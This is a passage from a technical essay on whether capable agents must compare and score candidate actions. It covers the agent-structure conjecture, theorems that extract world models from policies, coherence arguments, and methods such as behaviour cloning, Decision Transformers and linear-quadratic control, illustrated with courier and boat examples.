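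John Wentworth argues for search on the grounds that people can take on almost any job and work out how to do it, which suggests a single procedure that accepts the goal as an input. Planning also breaks into smaller planning problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle by way of Sacramento is two shorter routes, so a route-finder can call itself with new endpoints, provided it accepts any pair of endpoints. Useful rules of thumb also depend mostly on the environment rather than the goal. Someone who is short of time benefits from finding a free slot in the calendar first, whether they are planning a holiday or a dentist's appointment. A planner can even make such rules for itself by solving an easier version of the problem first. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route would be a straight line, so straight-line distance is a decent guide to which corridor to try.

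This is a good argument that a general system will reuse most of its machinery from one goal to the next, but a weaker one about what that machinery does. Dan, the courier who works backward, can accept any destination and apply the same procedure to the places in between without ever rating one road against another.

### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He didn't think the question was well specified, and he wanted people to find definitions that would make the claim both true and useful. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim trivially true. One candidate for such an architecture was a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one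 that the model predicts will lead to the goal. *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, also describes the structure as usually involving some search procedure.

A giant lookup table, like the courier's table of first roads for every trip and every set of closures, seems to refute the claim. Garrabrant asked where the table came from, since perhaps nobody can fill in that many good responses without using something that searches. He therefore broadened the conjecture to require an agent-like architecture in the program, its causal history, or the process that brought it to our attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table, because it takes something capable to pick out the good ones.

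In the discussion that followed, a commenter brought up the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp could be an agent, or it could be one part of a larger agent whose search took place among ancestral wasps. If evolution counts as a search and the wasps' ancestral surroundings as its world model, the conjecture becomes hard to deny, because the information needed to hit a target has to come from somewhere. Garrabrant wanted his definition to cover evolution, but he suspected that evolution can't get far beyond the wasp without producing a creature that does its own searching.

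Nobody has proved that suspicion. The stretched conjecture can't settle whether a system scores its options, because training is itself a search, so every trained network has a search in its history, including any that really are lookup tables. One 2026 post listed by LessWrong describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits.

In 2024 Alex Altair tried to state the question mathematically. In his setup, a policy and an environment take turns sending each other signals. You run every policy in a large class of environments, measure its overall performance, and discard the poor performers. Lookup tables survive this filter, so Altair also limits the length of a policy's description, which excludes large tables. He sets the limit no lower than the description length of a genuine agent, because too tight a limit would exclude every policy that performs well.

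The theorem Altair hopes for would take the length of a policy, how long it has run, and how far it falls short of ideal performance, and give the least amount of agent structure the policy must have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody has defined that scale. Altair says the idea isn't yet a conjecture, and that a disproof would be as exciting as a proof. A length limit also rules out tables but still allows short direct procedures, and the results on policy size show that some problems have such procedures and others very probably don't. The theorem could therefore hold for some classes of environments and fail for others.

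### Reading a world model off a policy

Richens and colleagues made more progress by asking only what a successful agent must know, not how it is built. They measured behaviour by success rates.

The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states are fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is given goals instead of a reward. The simplest goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in it. Sequences can also be combined with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how hard the repair is and how likely the robot is to find an engineer, so if the robot reliably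 picks the better option, its choices reveal information about both.

The proof turns this into a method of measurement. Suppose a courier's route crosses a drawbridge, and she gets across with probability P on each try. Her van has two buttons. She meets her goal if she presses the left button and then gets across at most k times in 25 tries, or if she presses the right button and then gets across more than k times. She can't influence the bridge, so all that matters is which button she presses, and she has to press it before the first try. These are the chances for P = 0.6.

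| k | At most k crossings | More than k crossings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.27 | 0.73 | right |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.59 | right |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.42 | left |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.27 | left |

As k rises, the better button changes once, close to the typical number of crossings. Someone who knows nothing about the bridge can set the courier this goal for each value of k and watch for the change. In this example the change comes at k = 15, so the estimate of P is (15 − ½)/25 = 0.58. By doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer can build a predictive model of the entire environment without looking inside the courier.

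The method works even when the courier is fairly incompetent. If she only has to succeed half as often as the best possible courier, she can change buttons at 14 or 16 instead of 15, but no further off, so the estimate lies between 0.54 and 0.62.

The general result is Theorem 1. If an agent's failure rate is at most δ on goals up to depth n, the estimate P̂ that an observer can derive from its policy satisfies

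|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The 25 tries at the bridge make a goal of depth 51, because each try has two sub-goals (getting to the bridge and the outcome) and the button adds one more. For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 if δ = 0 and at most 0.14 if δ = 0.5. At depth 5,001, the error is at most 0.01 if δ = 0. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, which is twice P, so the agent may not know whether the event happens at all.

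The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to handle every goal up to depth n.

Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if an agent pursues only goals it can achieve with its next move, its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. If every action has the same effect, for example, any choice is optimal, so an agent could choose perfectly whatever the probabilities were. A short-sighted agent needs to know at most which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

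The extraction method was tested on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of exploring without a goal. The average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.034 with 10,000 steps and depth 50. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced the error to 0.031, presumably because the agents' own knowledge was no more accurate than that. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant that Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them.

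The researchers built the agents in this experiment around an explicit learned model and had them plan with it, so the experiment is not evidence that agents develop world models on their own. The extraction method had access only to the policy, but the agents already had a model for it to recover.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, in the sense that an observer could work one out from it. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows about its environment in any deeper sense. The theorem also has little to do with internal criteria. They point out that planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their own method recovers the model from a policy and a goal. Because the observer has to supply the goal, they can't learn from the result what the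 agent's own standard is, or whether it has one.

### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state, neither of which is true of most real systems. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions. Agents that randomise still reveal their environment, though less precisely. For 25 tries at the bridge with P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the new bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the old one.

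The failure rate also has to be below one half. In the drawbridge example, a courier who tosses a coin to pick her button commits to each option half the time. The two options' chances of success add up to 1, so she succeeds exactly half the time. No courier can succeed more than 100% of the time, so her rate is at least half of the best achievable rate, even though she knows nothing about the bridge. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be much less general. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, but an observer can manage with a set that grows only singly exponentially.

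Another weak point is the demand that an agent do well on every goal in the set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with a demand for good average performance. The proof treats each goal as a bet on whether something will happen. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let w be the chance that the agent bets on the wrong side. The agent's regret, meaning the share of the best achievable success rate that it loses, is then

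w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an event with probability 0.8, m is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 bets wrongly only 4% of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, the same regret is compatible with betting wrongly 76% of the time, because a wrong bet is barely worse than a right one. So a competent agent has to make only the distinctions that matter for its tasks. If the tasks never test some distinction, no theorem of this kind can show that the agent makes it.

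Hidden states add a requirement on memory. When an agent sees only part of its environment, two different histories can end in the same view. If the right bet differs between them by a clear margin, an agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet wrongly in one of them. Nayebi derives a lower limit on regret from this, so an agent with low enough regret must have different memories of the two histories. The same reasoning applies when a change in circumstances reverses the right bet. Nayebi compares the lasting internal variables that track such changes to moods or bodily drives. These variables are about as close as the theorems come to evaluation, but they still fall well short of it. A courier can meet the requirement without scoring any actions, by remembering that it is a strike day and following one fixed rule on strike days and another on other days.

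In one of the negative results, Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is the same on every test, although the probabilities behind the bets differ. An agent can therefore choose the best bet every time, while an observer can learn from its choices only whether each probability is above or below one half. To recover the actual probabilities, the observer has to offer other choices, such as one between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins 70% of the time. Like the theorems on action-values, this result suggests that choosing well takes less information than knowing how good each choice is.

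In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must act in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same spot, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that spot with a different memory in each. They tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, and the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in half of the episodes. An agent that guesses reaches the goal half the time.

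An agent without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes. It often wavered at the fork because training had pushed it toward both arms. An agent that could see its last three steps reached 88%, and two with recurrent memory reached 75% and 78%. When the agents first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier trained on their internal states did no better than chance at identifying whether the controls were swapped, because nothing in the corridor reveals this. After the agents had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the three with memory, and still at chance for the one without. A recurrent agent that was given information about the controls also reached only 78%, so part of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of training rather than from memory.

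A second theorem in the same paper does involve evaluation, but as a premise. Yamin and colleagues assume that the agent's memory contains enough to estimate action-values for a set of test goals, and they prove that the memory then also contains an approximate model of what each action does. This doesn't show that knowledge requires evaluation. Their experiment doesn't show it either, because the researchers built all the agents as deep Q-networks, which calculate an action-value for every available move and normally take the move with the highest value.

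### Good regulators and utility functions

People have often cited two older results as proof that capable systems must have a certain internal structure. One is the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues think this summary greatly overstates the theorem. The theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed assignment of responses a model.

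But the assignment can be the same response every time. If a greenhouse stays at a steady temperature as long as its vent is open, whatever the weather, then a vent that has rusted open regulates it perfectly and counts, by this standard, as a model of the greenhouse. Nayebi connects the problem to short horizons, because a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task requires several coordinated steps. The newer theorems exclude such cases by testing agents on long sequences, or on sets of bets where no single answer is nearly always right. Even a repaired version would establish only that the regulator has a model, not that it rates its options.

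Utility theory looks more promising because it is at least about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. The usual argument for the axioms is that violating them costs money. Suppose a courier prefers the red van to the blue one, the blue to the green, and the green to the red. If she pays a penny each time she swaps to a van she prefers, after three swaps she will have her original van and three fewer pennies. Proponents argue that a capable agent shouldn't be open to exploitation like this, and so will have a utility function. Such arguments, known as coherence arguments, have been popular in AI safety.

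Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that coherence arguments don't rule out any behaviour. For example, a courier who turns north at every junction regardless of the address maximises expected utility if we assign 1 to every history in which she always turns north and 0 to the rest. Since we can do this for any behaviour, learning that a system maximises some utility function tells us nothing about how it will act, let alone how it decides.

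One can block this by allowing only sensible utility functions, such as those that depend on delivery times alone. The northbound courier then fails the test, so the claim has some content again. But it is still a claim about behaviour, and we can't tell Ann from Cora by their behaviour. Even with this restriction, the theorem shows only that an agent acts as if it were maximising a utility function.

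Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about beliefs. Savage's method can assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random, which doesn't show that acting at random requires a model. They also note that Savage needs a complete ranking of the available actions, while a policy reveals only the agent's top choice. Their alternative method makes weaker assumptions. If an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, the method recovers that model, including its mistakes. That would help anyone who wants to know what a system believes, but the method assumes that the agent has a model, and the goals are still supplied from outside.

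### From knowledge to evaluation

So there is a proof that competence implies knowledge, for agents that pursue goals several steps deep and for the parts of the environment that those goals test. The further step from knowledge to evaluation is unproved, and a small counterexample shows that it is false for the goals used in the proof of Theorem 1.

The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A table listing the better first move for each combination at each of 25 values of k would have 50,000 one-bit entries, or about 6 kilobytes. Another 400 entries would give a good action for getting from each state to each other state. An agent that only looks up its actions in these tables does as well as possible on every either-or goal, and an observer can extract a world model from it with an error of at most 0.10 for any transition.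 Yet the agent never compares candidate actions and has no ratings of them.

Garrabrant would ask who filled in the lists. Someone probably did it by comparing probabilities, which is evaluation, but that evaluation happened before the agent existed.

The lists are small because the goals are so uniform. A general agent, as Richens and colleagues define it, has to handle all goals up to a given depth, and their number grows doubly exponentially, so no list could hold them. The agent would need a procedure that takes in a new goal and works out what to do. That procedure may well compare options for many goals, but to prove that it must, someone would have to show that every procedure short enough to store and fast enough to run represents several candidates and lets their ratings decide. The extraction theorems can't show this, because they treat the agent as a black box and would hold whether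 or not its procedure scores candidates. Altair's programme aims at roughly the right target, but it still has no definition of the structure it is meant to detect.

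## Ways of acting well without comparing candidates

Engineers have built many systems that act well without scoring candidate actions, and these are the most direct challenge to the claim that general reasoning requires scoring. In most of them, however, someone or something evaluated options earlier, so the important questions are at what stage that evaluation happened and how well the system handles unfamiliar problems.

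### Copying a demonstrator

For behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy demonstrators, Zhu writes the objective as

max_θ Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t, g)

where θ stands for the network's weights and the sum covers every recorded action a_t, with the history h_t and the task g. Suppose a demonstrator took the middle road and the network had given that road a probability of 0.2. The term for this example is log 0.2, or −1.61, and it rises to −0.22 if training lifts the probability to 0.8. If anyone compared journey times, it was the demonstrator.

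Cloning applies more widely than one might expect. Zhu's examples include RT-2 and OpenVLA, which represent a robot's movements as tokens, the units of text that language models process, and train a network to predict the next one. But a cloned policy needs demonstrations of everything it might have to do, and it must also act in situations created by its own mistakes. A courier trained by cloning who chooses correctly at 99% of junctions gets through 100 junctions without an error only 37% of the time, and after an error she may be in a street that no demonstrator visited. The training objective also doesn't reward the network for doing better than its demonstrators.

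Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested that last limit in Go on a small 9×9 board. One agent learned from the games of 100 top players, and another learned from reward alone, starting from random play. The reward-trained agent won every game between them. The imitator was then trained on reward too, with a penalty for drifting from what it had copied. It still lost 66% of games under a mild penalty and 92% under a strict one.

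The demonstrator can also be a search program. Distilling a search into a network means running the slow search on many problems, recording the action it picks for each, and training the network to pick the same one. If Ann plans 10,000 trips with random closures and a network learns to reproduce her first turn, the result is a version of Cora who can handle closed streets. Some networks distilled in roughly this way play strong chess without searching. AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, repeats this process. Its network guides a search and learns to imitate the outcome, and the improved network then guides a better search.

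A network that learns Ann's choices works like Cora, while one that learns her estimated times works like Ben, who still compares three numbers at the junction. Copying choices doesn't guarantee that the network avoids comparison, because one with enough layers might reproduce Ann's turns by comparing a few routes internally. Distillation also doesn't remove the circuit limits on a network of fixed depth, however good the search it copies.

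### Learning from reward

Policy-gradient training needs no demonstrator. The policy tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more likely, r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward so far, and α sets the step size. *Refining Manually-Designed Symbol Grounding and High-Level Planning by Policy Gradients* (2018) gives the basic version, which Williams published in 1992 as REINFORCE. This version has no baseline and uses the discounted total of later rewards for r. *GRACE* (2025) states the rule for language models, where the action is a whole response to a prompt.

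Suppose a new courier has equal preferences for the three roads, so she takes each with probability 1/3. Her reward r is minus the journey time in minutes, and her baseline b is −13. She takes the middle road and arrives in 11 minutes, so r − b is 2. With α = 0.1, her preference for the middle road goes up by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.133, and the other two go down by 0.067 each. Her probability of taking the middle road next time is 0.38. If she then takes the south road and needs 15 minutes, r − b is −2 and that road becomes less likely. Without a baseline, every road would become less likely after she tried it, and slower roads would lose more. This works on average, but learning is much noisier.

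So the roads are compared, but over many days, using scores that come from the city one at a time. At the junction she has only her current preferences.

The reward is a multiplier in this rule that determines how far and in which direction the weights move. The finished network runs without it. A courier trained on minutes therefore need not represent minutes, though she might. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, whether she took the middle road because she had worked out the times or for the café. Many implementations train a second network to estimate the baseline. That network does evaluate situations, but engineers can delete it after training.

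Reward training works for games, robots and language models, as long as the policy sometimes succeeds by chance. If the only reward comes from opening a lock with a four-digit code, a random policy needs about 10,000 tries before it learns anything.

### Asking for a result

A policy can also take the desired result as an input. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) starts from the observation that any behaviour is a perfect example of how to get the result it produced. A slow drive that takes 18 minutes, for example, still shows how to arrive in 18 minutes. The policy can therefore learn from both good and bad trips, as long as each is labelled with its result.

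*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the type of network behind language models to produce actions without comparing candidates. Each recorded trajectory becomes a sequence of returns-to-go (the total reward still to come), states and actions, and the network learns to predict each action from what precedes it. A user then enters a target return and the starting state. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the target. Suppose a courier loses a point per minute and her target is −11. The network outputs the middle road, she reaches the market after six minutes, and the remaining target is −5. In the records, couriers who finished five minutes after reaching the market took the back lane from there, so the network outputs the back lane.

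The simplest demonstration in "Decision Transformer" used random walks on a small graph as training data, with a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal. At test time, the network was biased towards the highest plausible return at each node, and its actions traced shortest paths even though the training walks were not directed at the goal. This works because if the goal is two steps from a node, for example, every random walk that reached it in two steps began with a step along a shortest path, so predicting how such a walk begins gives the right action.

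They also tested the method on Atari games, using 1% of an earlier agent's recorded play. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player. Conservative Q-learning is a strong method that learns action-values.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
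| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer's Breakout score varied a lot between training runs, and it did clearly worse than conservative Q-learning on Qbert. On simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning. Chen and colleagues then tried cloning only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, and on most tasks the best of these versions did about as well as the Decision Transformer. This comparison slightly favours cloning, because the right percentage can only be found by trying each version. Still, it suggests that much of the Decision Transformer's success comes from imitating the better records.

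Evaluation enters here through the labels, which someone computes by adding up rewards, and through the choice of a target. In the graph example, the program also favors high returns over low ones, but this is a choice between results, and nothing rates one action against another.

The labels can mislead when outcomes depend partly on luck. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a game with three actions, which the data-collecting policy picks equally often. The first always returns 1. The second is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third is a gamble that never returns exactly 1. Of the records with a return of 1, two thirds come from the safe action and one third from lucky gambles. A policy with a target of 1 copies those proportions and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, however much data it has.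 Paster et al. prove that such a policy can reliably hit a target only if knowing that a record hit the target gives no extra information about how the environment behaved.

To fix this, they group the records so that group membership carries no information about luck, then label each record with its group's average return. With these labels, the policy scored the full 1.0 in the gambling game, where the ordinary version scored −0.02. In the number puzzle 2048, its best score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 for a method based on action-values. The fix adds evaluation, but only before the policy acts. In environments without chance, the problem doesn't arise, and *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that training of this kind reaches an optimal policy.

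A closely related method is to imitate only the successes, which is common practice in training language models to reason. Russo (2026) analyzes this method in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is its old probability times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. Suppose a courier uses two roads equally often and is on time for 90% of trips on one and 60% on the other, or 75% overall. If she imitates her punctual trips, she takes the better road with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.6, and her overall rate rises to 78%. The success rates in this calculation are action-values, but nobody estimates them, because they are already reflected in how often each road appears among the successes.

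In a one-step problem like this, the relative improvement equals the squared ratio of the spread in success rates to their average, here (0.15/0.75)² = 0.04. If the spread is small, the improvement is tiny. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of imitating successes closes 1% of the gap to always picking the better option, and it would take about 230 rounds to pick it 99% of the time. Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. The gambler example is consistent with this, because the chance of getting a return of 1 rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The average return also rises, but it stays far below the 1 that the safe action guarantees, because the target doesn't reflect the size of a losing gamble's loss.

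*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies trajectory stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Suppose the records contain two trips across town through the station. One took 5 minutes to reach the station and 10 minutes from there to the destination, and the other took 9 and 6. Combining the faster halves gives an 11-minute trip that isn't in the records. Dynamic programming finds this trip because it gives the station a value of 6 minutes regardless of how the driver got there. A Decision Transformer with a target of 15 minutes that starts on the faster road has 10 minutes left at the station, so it takes the slower route out.

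### Calculating the answer

Some problems can be solved by a procedure that leads directly to the answer. For example, to solve 2x + y = 11 and x + 3y = 18, we can double the second equation and subtract the first, which gives 5y = 25, so y = 5 and x = 3. This method, Gaussian elimination, finds the right pair of numbers out of infinitely many without trying any others. It can solve a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns the same way, in a few hundred million multiplications. It doesn't need to check candidates along the way because mathematicians have already proved that each step preserves the solutions.

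Programs that solve equations this way usually compare the leading coefficients of the remaining equations and start with the equation whose coefficient is largest, to limit rounding errors. This is scoring, but it ranks ways of doing the next step and does not determine the answer.

One problem in control theory can be solved by calculating the action itself. Let x be a boat's distance from the centre of a channel. At each step the helmsman applies a correction u, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and incurs a penalty of x² + u². Correcting the whole error at once incurs a large steering penalty, while correcting it slowly leaves the boat off centre for longer.

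Doubling x doubles every later position and correction, which quadruples the cost, so the lowest possible total cost from x onwards must be px² for some number p. It has to satisfy

px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + p(x + u)² ]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + 2p(x + u) = 0, or u = −px/(1 + p). Putting this back in gives p = 1 + p/(1 + p), which simplifies to p² = p + 1. The positive solution is p = 1.618, the golden ratio, and the best correction is u = −0.618x.

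The equation for p is the simplest case of the Riccati equation, which engineers solve to find the best controller for any system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With a deadline, the share of the error to correct depends on how much time is left. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) solves this problem for six steps. From the last step back to the first, the shares are 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6154, 0.6176 and 0.6180. The non-zero shares are ratios of Fibonacci numbers, such as 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13, and quickly converge to about 0.618.

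From a start 10 metres off centre, the rule gives a total penalty of 161.8, compared with 166.7 for halving the error at every step and 200 for removing it all at once. The controller never calculates these alternatives. It only multiplies x by −0.618, and the result is optimal for every x, including distances no boat has ever been off centre. The derivation does minimise over every possible correction u, but that was done once, by algebra, before the boat left harbour.

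Random gusts don't change the formula. If fog hides the boat's position, Zhu explains, the best controller for a linear system with normally distributed noise estimates x from its instruments and applies the same formula to the estimate. A rock in the channel means the objective is no longer quadratic, and −0.618x may steer the boat onto it. Engineers often use model predictive control in such cases, which optimises a short plan from the current state, carries out only the first action, and optimises again. Whether this involves scoring depends on the optimisation method.

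### Working back from the goal

Dan also calculates what to do, but he works backwards from the goal, finding at each stage what would have to be true just before. To get into a locked office he needs the key, the key is at reception, and reception closes at five, so he goes to reception now. Each action has preconditions, and those that don't yet hold become the next goals. The designer evaluates only whether the descriptions of the actions are right, and the method works for any goal that those descriptions can express.

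Planning by sub-goals becomes difficult when there are several ways to reach a sub-goal. With three ways at each of ten stages, there are 59,049 chains, many of which may be slow or impossible. A planner can pick at random, as the one resembling Dan does, and accept a 13-minute trip. It can also back up whenever a chain fails, which finds a working plan but not necessarily a good one. If the plan's quality matters, the planner has to prefer some chains to others, which means scoring them.

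Constraint propagation solves a problem by ruling out options. Suppose four guests, Eve, Finn, Gita and Hugo, need seats in a row. Eve must have the left end, Finn must sit next to her, and Gita can't sit at either end. The solver starts with all four names listed for every seat. It puts Eve in seat 1 and removes her name from the other lists. Finn must then take seat 2. Gita can't sit at the right end, so she takes seat 3, and Hugo takes seat 4. The solver finds this arrangement without evaluating any of the 24 possible seating plans.

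By the three-part test, this is closer to scoring than it looks. The solver lists several candidates for each seat and applies rules to them, and the rejections determine the outcome, whereas Dan never thinks of the roads he doesn't need. But the solver rates candidates only as possible or impossible, and only for single seats. If two seating plans survive, these ratings don't show which is better. If the deductions run out before the puzzle is solved, as they do in hard sudoku puzzles, the solver has to guess a name and see what follows.

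### Feedback and layers

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the desired one, called the set-point. It doesn't compare heating with not heating, because its designer already knew that heating makes rooms warmer.

This gives the thermostat a flexibility that Cora lacks. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat heats for longer, although it has no information about windows. It doesn't need to predict the effect of each action, because the thermometer measures the result. Delay causes errors, because a radiator that takes half an hour to warm up will still be heating after the room has reached its target. Tasks that require moving away from the goal first are a worse problem. A courier who always drives to reduce the straight-line distance to a hospital will get stuck on the opposite bank of a river if reaching the bridge means driving away from the hospital.

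Control loops can do more when they are stacked, with the output of each loop becoming the set-point of the one below. A driver who is running late raises her target speed, the speed loop raises the set-point for engine power, and a lower loop presses the pedal until the power is right. On a hill, the speed drops and the pedal goes down further without any change in the higher loops. Still higher loops could hold a career or a friendship steady. But someone or something has to determine which direction each loop should push. That is simple for the pedal but not for "become a doctor", because many different things could reduce the error, and picking one of them looks a lot like the original problem of choosing among candidate actions.

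Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots in layers from the 1980s on. In a typical design, the lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Because Brooks fixed the priorities in the wiring, the robot didn't have to weigh wandering against exploring. Richens and colleagues summarise his 1991 view as holding that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action. They think the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely confirmed this.

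The usual objection to Brooks's robots is that they can't plan far ahead. A robot that reacts to what it senses can pick up a key it happens to see, but it won't fetch one from another building for a door it will reach this afternoon. A theorem strengthens this objection by showing that an agent that succeeds at goals many steps deep must have a policy that encodes a world model. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent needs a world model for tasks where the next move shows whether things are going well, and Brooks's robots mostly handled tasks of that kind. So he was probably wrong about world models, at least for agents with distant goals. But he could still be right that a system doesn't have to compare options, which is a separate question.

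### Predicting an expert, or remembering one

A system can also act by predicting what a competent person would do next. This is behaviour cloning with a very broad set of demonstrators, and a language model trained on text is the obvious example. The people who wrote the text did the evaluation when they considered several proofs or recipes and mostly wrote down the one that worked.

Han and colleagues think this is a weakness. Most text records what people concluded but not how they got there, much as the record of a Go game lists the moves without the reasons. In their view, a network trained on such text can learn surface patterns instead of the method behind them. They gave models tasks that the models could easily do in ordinary programming languages, but required two deliberately awkward languages, with the complete rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and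 29% in the other. Even OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. Current models are far more capable than these 2024 models, so the figures are weak evidence of today's limits. But they illustrate how a predictor can use an algorithm in one notation and fail to apply it in another.

Knowing that a system predicts actions doesn't show how it does so, though. Suppose someone has to predict which road Ann will take in a city new to them both. A rule of thumb such as "she likes main roads" will work in some cities, but in others the only reliable way to predict her choice may be to trace the routes and compare them, as she does. The better the demonstrators are at unfamiliar problems, the more a good predictor may have to do the same work they do.

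A retrieval system stores old problems with their solutions, finds the stored problem most like the current one, and reuses its solution with a few changes. Experienced people often seem to choose in a similar way. Retrieval doesn't pass the three-part test because, although the system rates several stored cases by similarity and takes the best, it is rating situations, not actions. If the solutions attached to two cases were swapped, their similarity scores would stay the same and the system would carry out the wrong solution. Retrieval fails when a small difference matters, as when today's trip is the same as yesterday's except that the lane is shut.

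### Improving a single plan

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a planner has a single plan and a differentiable model, which lets it compute how a small change to the plan would affect the predicted cost. It repeatedly adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. For the boat at x = 10, the cost of a first correction u, with the best steering afterwards, is 100 + u² + 1.618(10 + u)². Starting from u = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the planner moves to −3.24, then −4.78, then −5.51, and converges to −6.18.

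A planner that follows the slope of a cost function represents several candidate plans along the way, so it meets the first of the three conditions. It also has an internal criterion, and a different cost function would have led it to a different action. But it need never calculate the cost of any candidate, because it uses only the slope, which gives the direction of improvement from the current plan. On a strict reading, it fails the second condition because it never rates a candidate. It seems fair to reply that a slope compares a plan with its closest neighbours, so whether the planner meets the second condition depends on how literally one takes "rates".

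Many practical versions choose a step length by calculating the objective at several lengths and keeping the best, which is scoring. None of them can jump between very different plans, so a planner that starts with the north road can keep improving its driving on that road indefinitely without ever discovering the market.

A diffusion planner is trained on recorded plans with random noise added, and learns to remove the noise. To act, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up over many steps until a plan emerges. Zhu describes a version called Diffusion Policy, which generates short sequences of robot actions, and classes it as supervised policy learning despite its unusual training objective. It works well when a situation has several sensible answers. If half the demonstrators pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a network that averages them drives into the tree, while a diffusion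 model passes on one side or the other.

The partly denoised plans aren't competing candidates, and nothing scores them, so a plain diffusion planner fails the test as cloning does. Engineers can add a second network that estimates how good a noisy plan will turn out to be, and use its gradient to push each denoising step towards better plans. That version belongs with gradient refinement. They can also generate 16 plans, score them all and keep the best, which passes the test. The term "diffusion planner" therefore describes how plans are generated, but doesn't specify whether anything compares them.

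### Is a perfect search just control?

The boat can reach the same correction in different ways.

| Method | Work at the moment of choice | Candidates rated |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Calculate the cost of 1,000 random corrections | 1,000 |
| Gradient refinement | Calculate about ten slopes | None, on a strict reading |
| Formula | Multiply x by −0.618 | None |

One could see search and optimal control as a single method at different levels of efficiency. A better search wastes less effort on bad candidates, and a perfectly efficient one would never consider a suboptimal action, which seems to make it the same as optimal control. On this view, a system compares candidates because it doesn't yet know which action is best.

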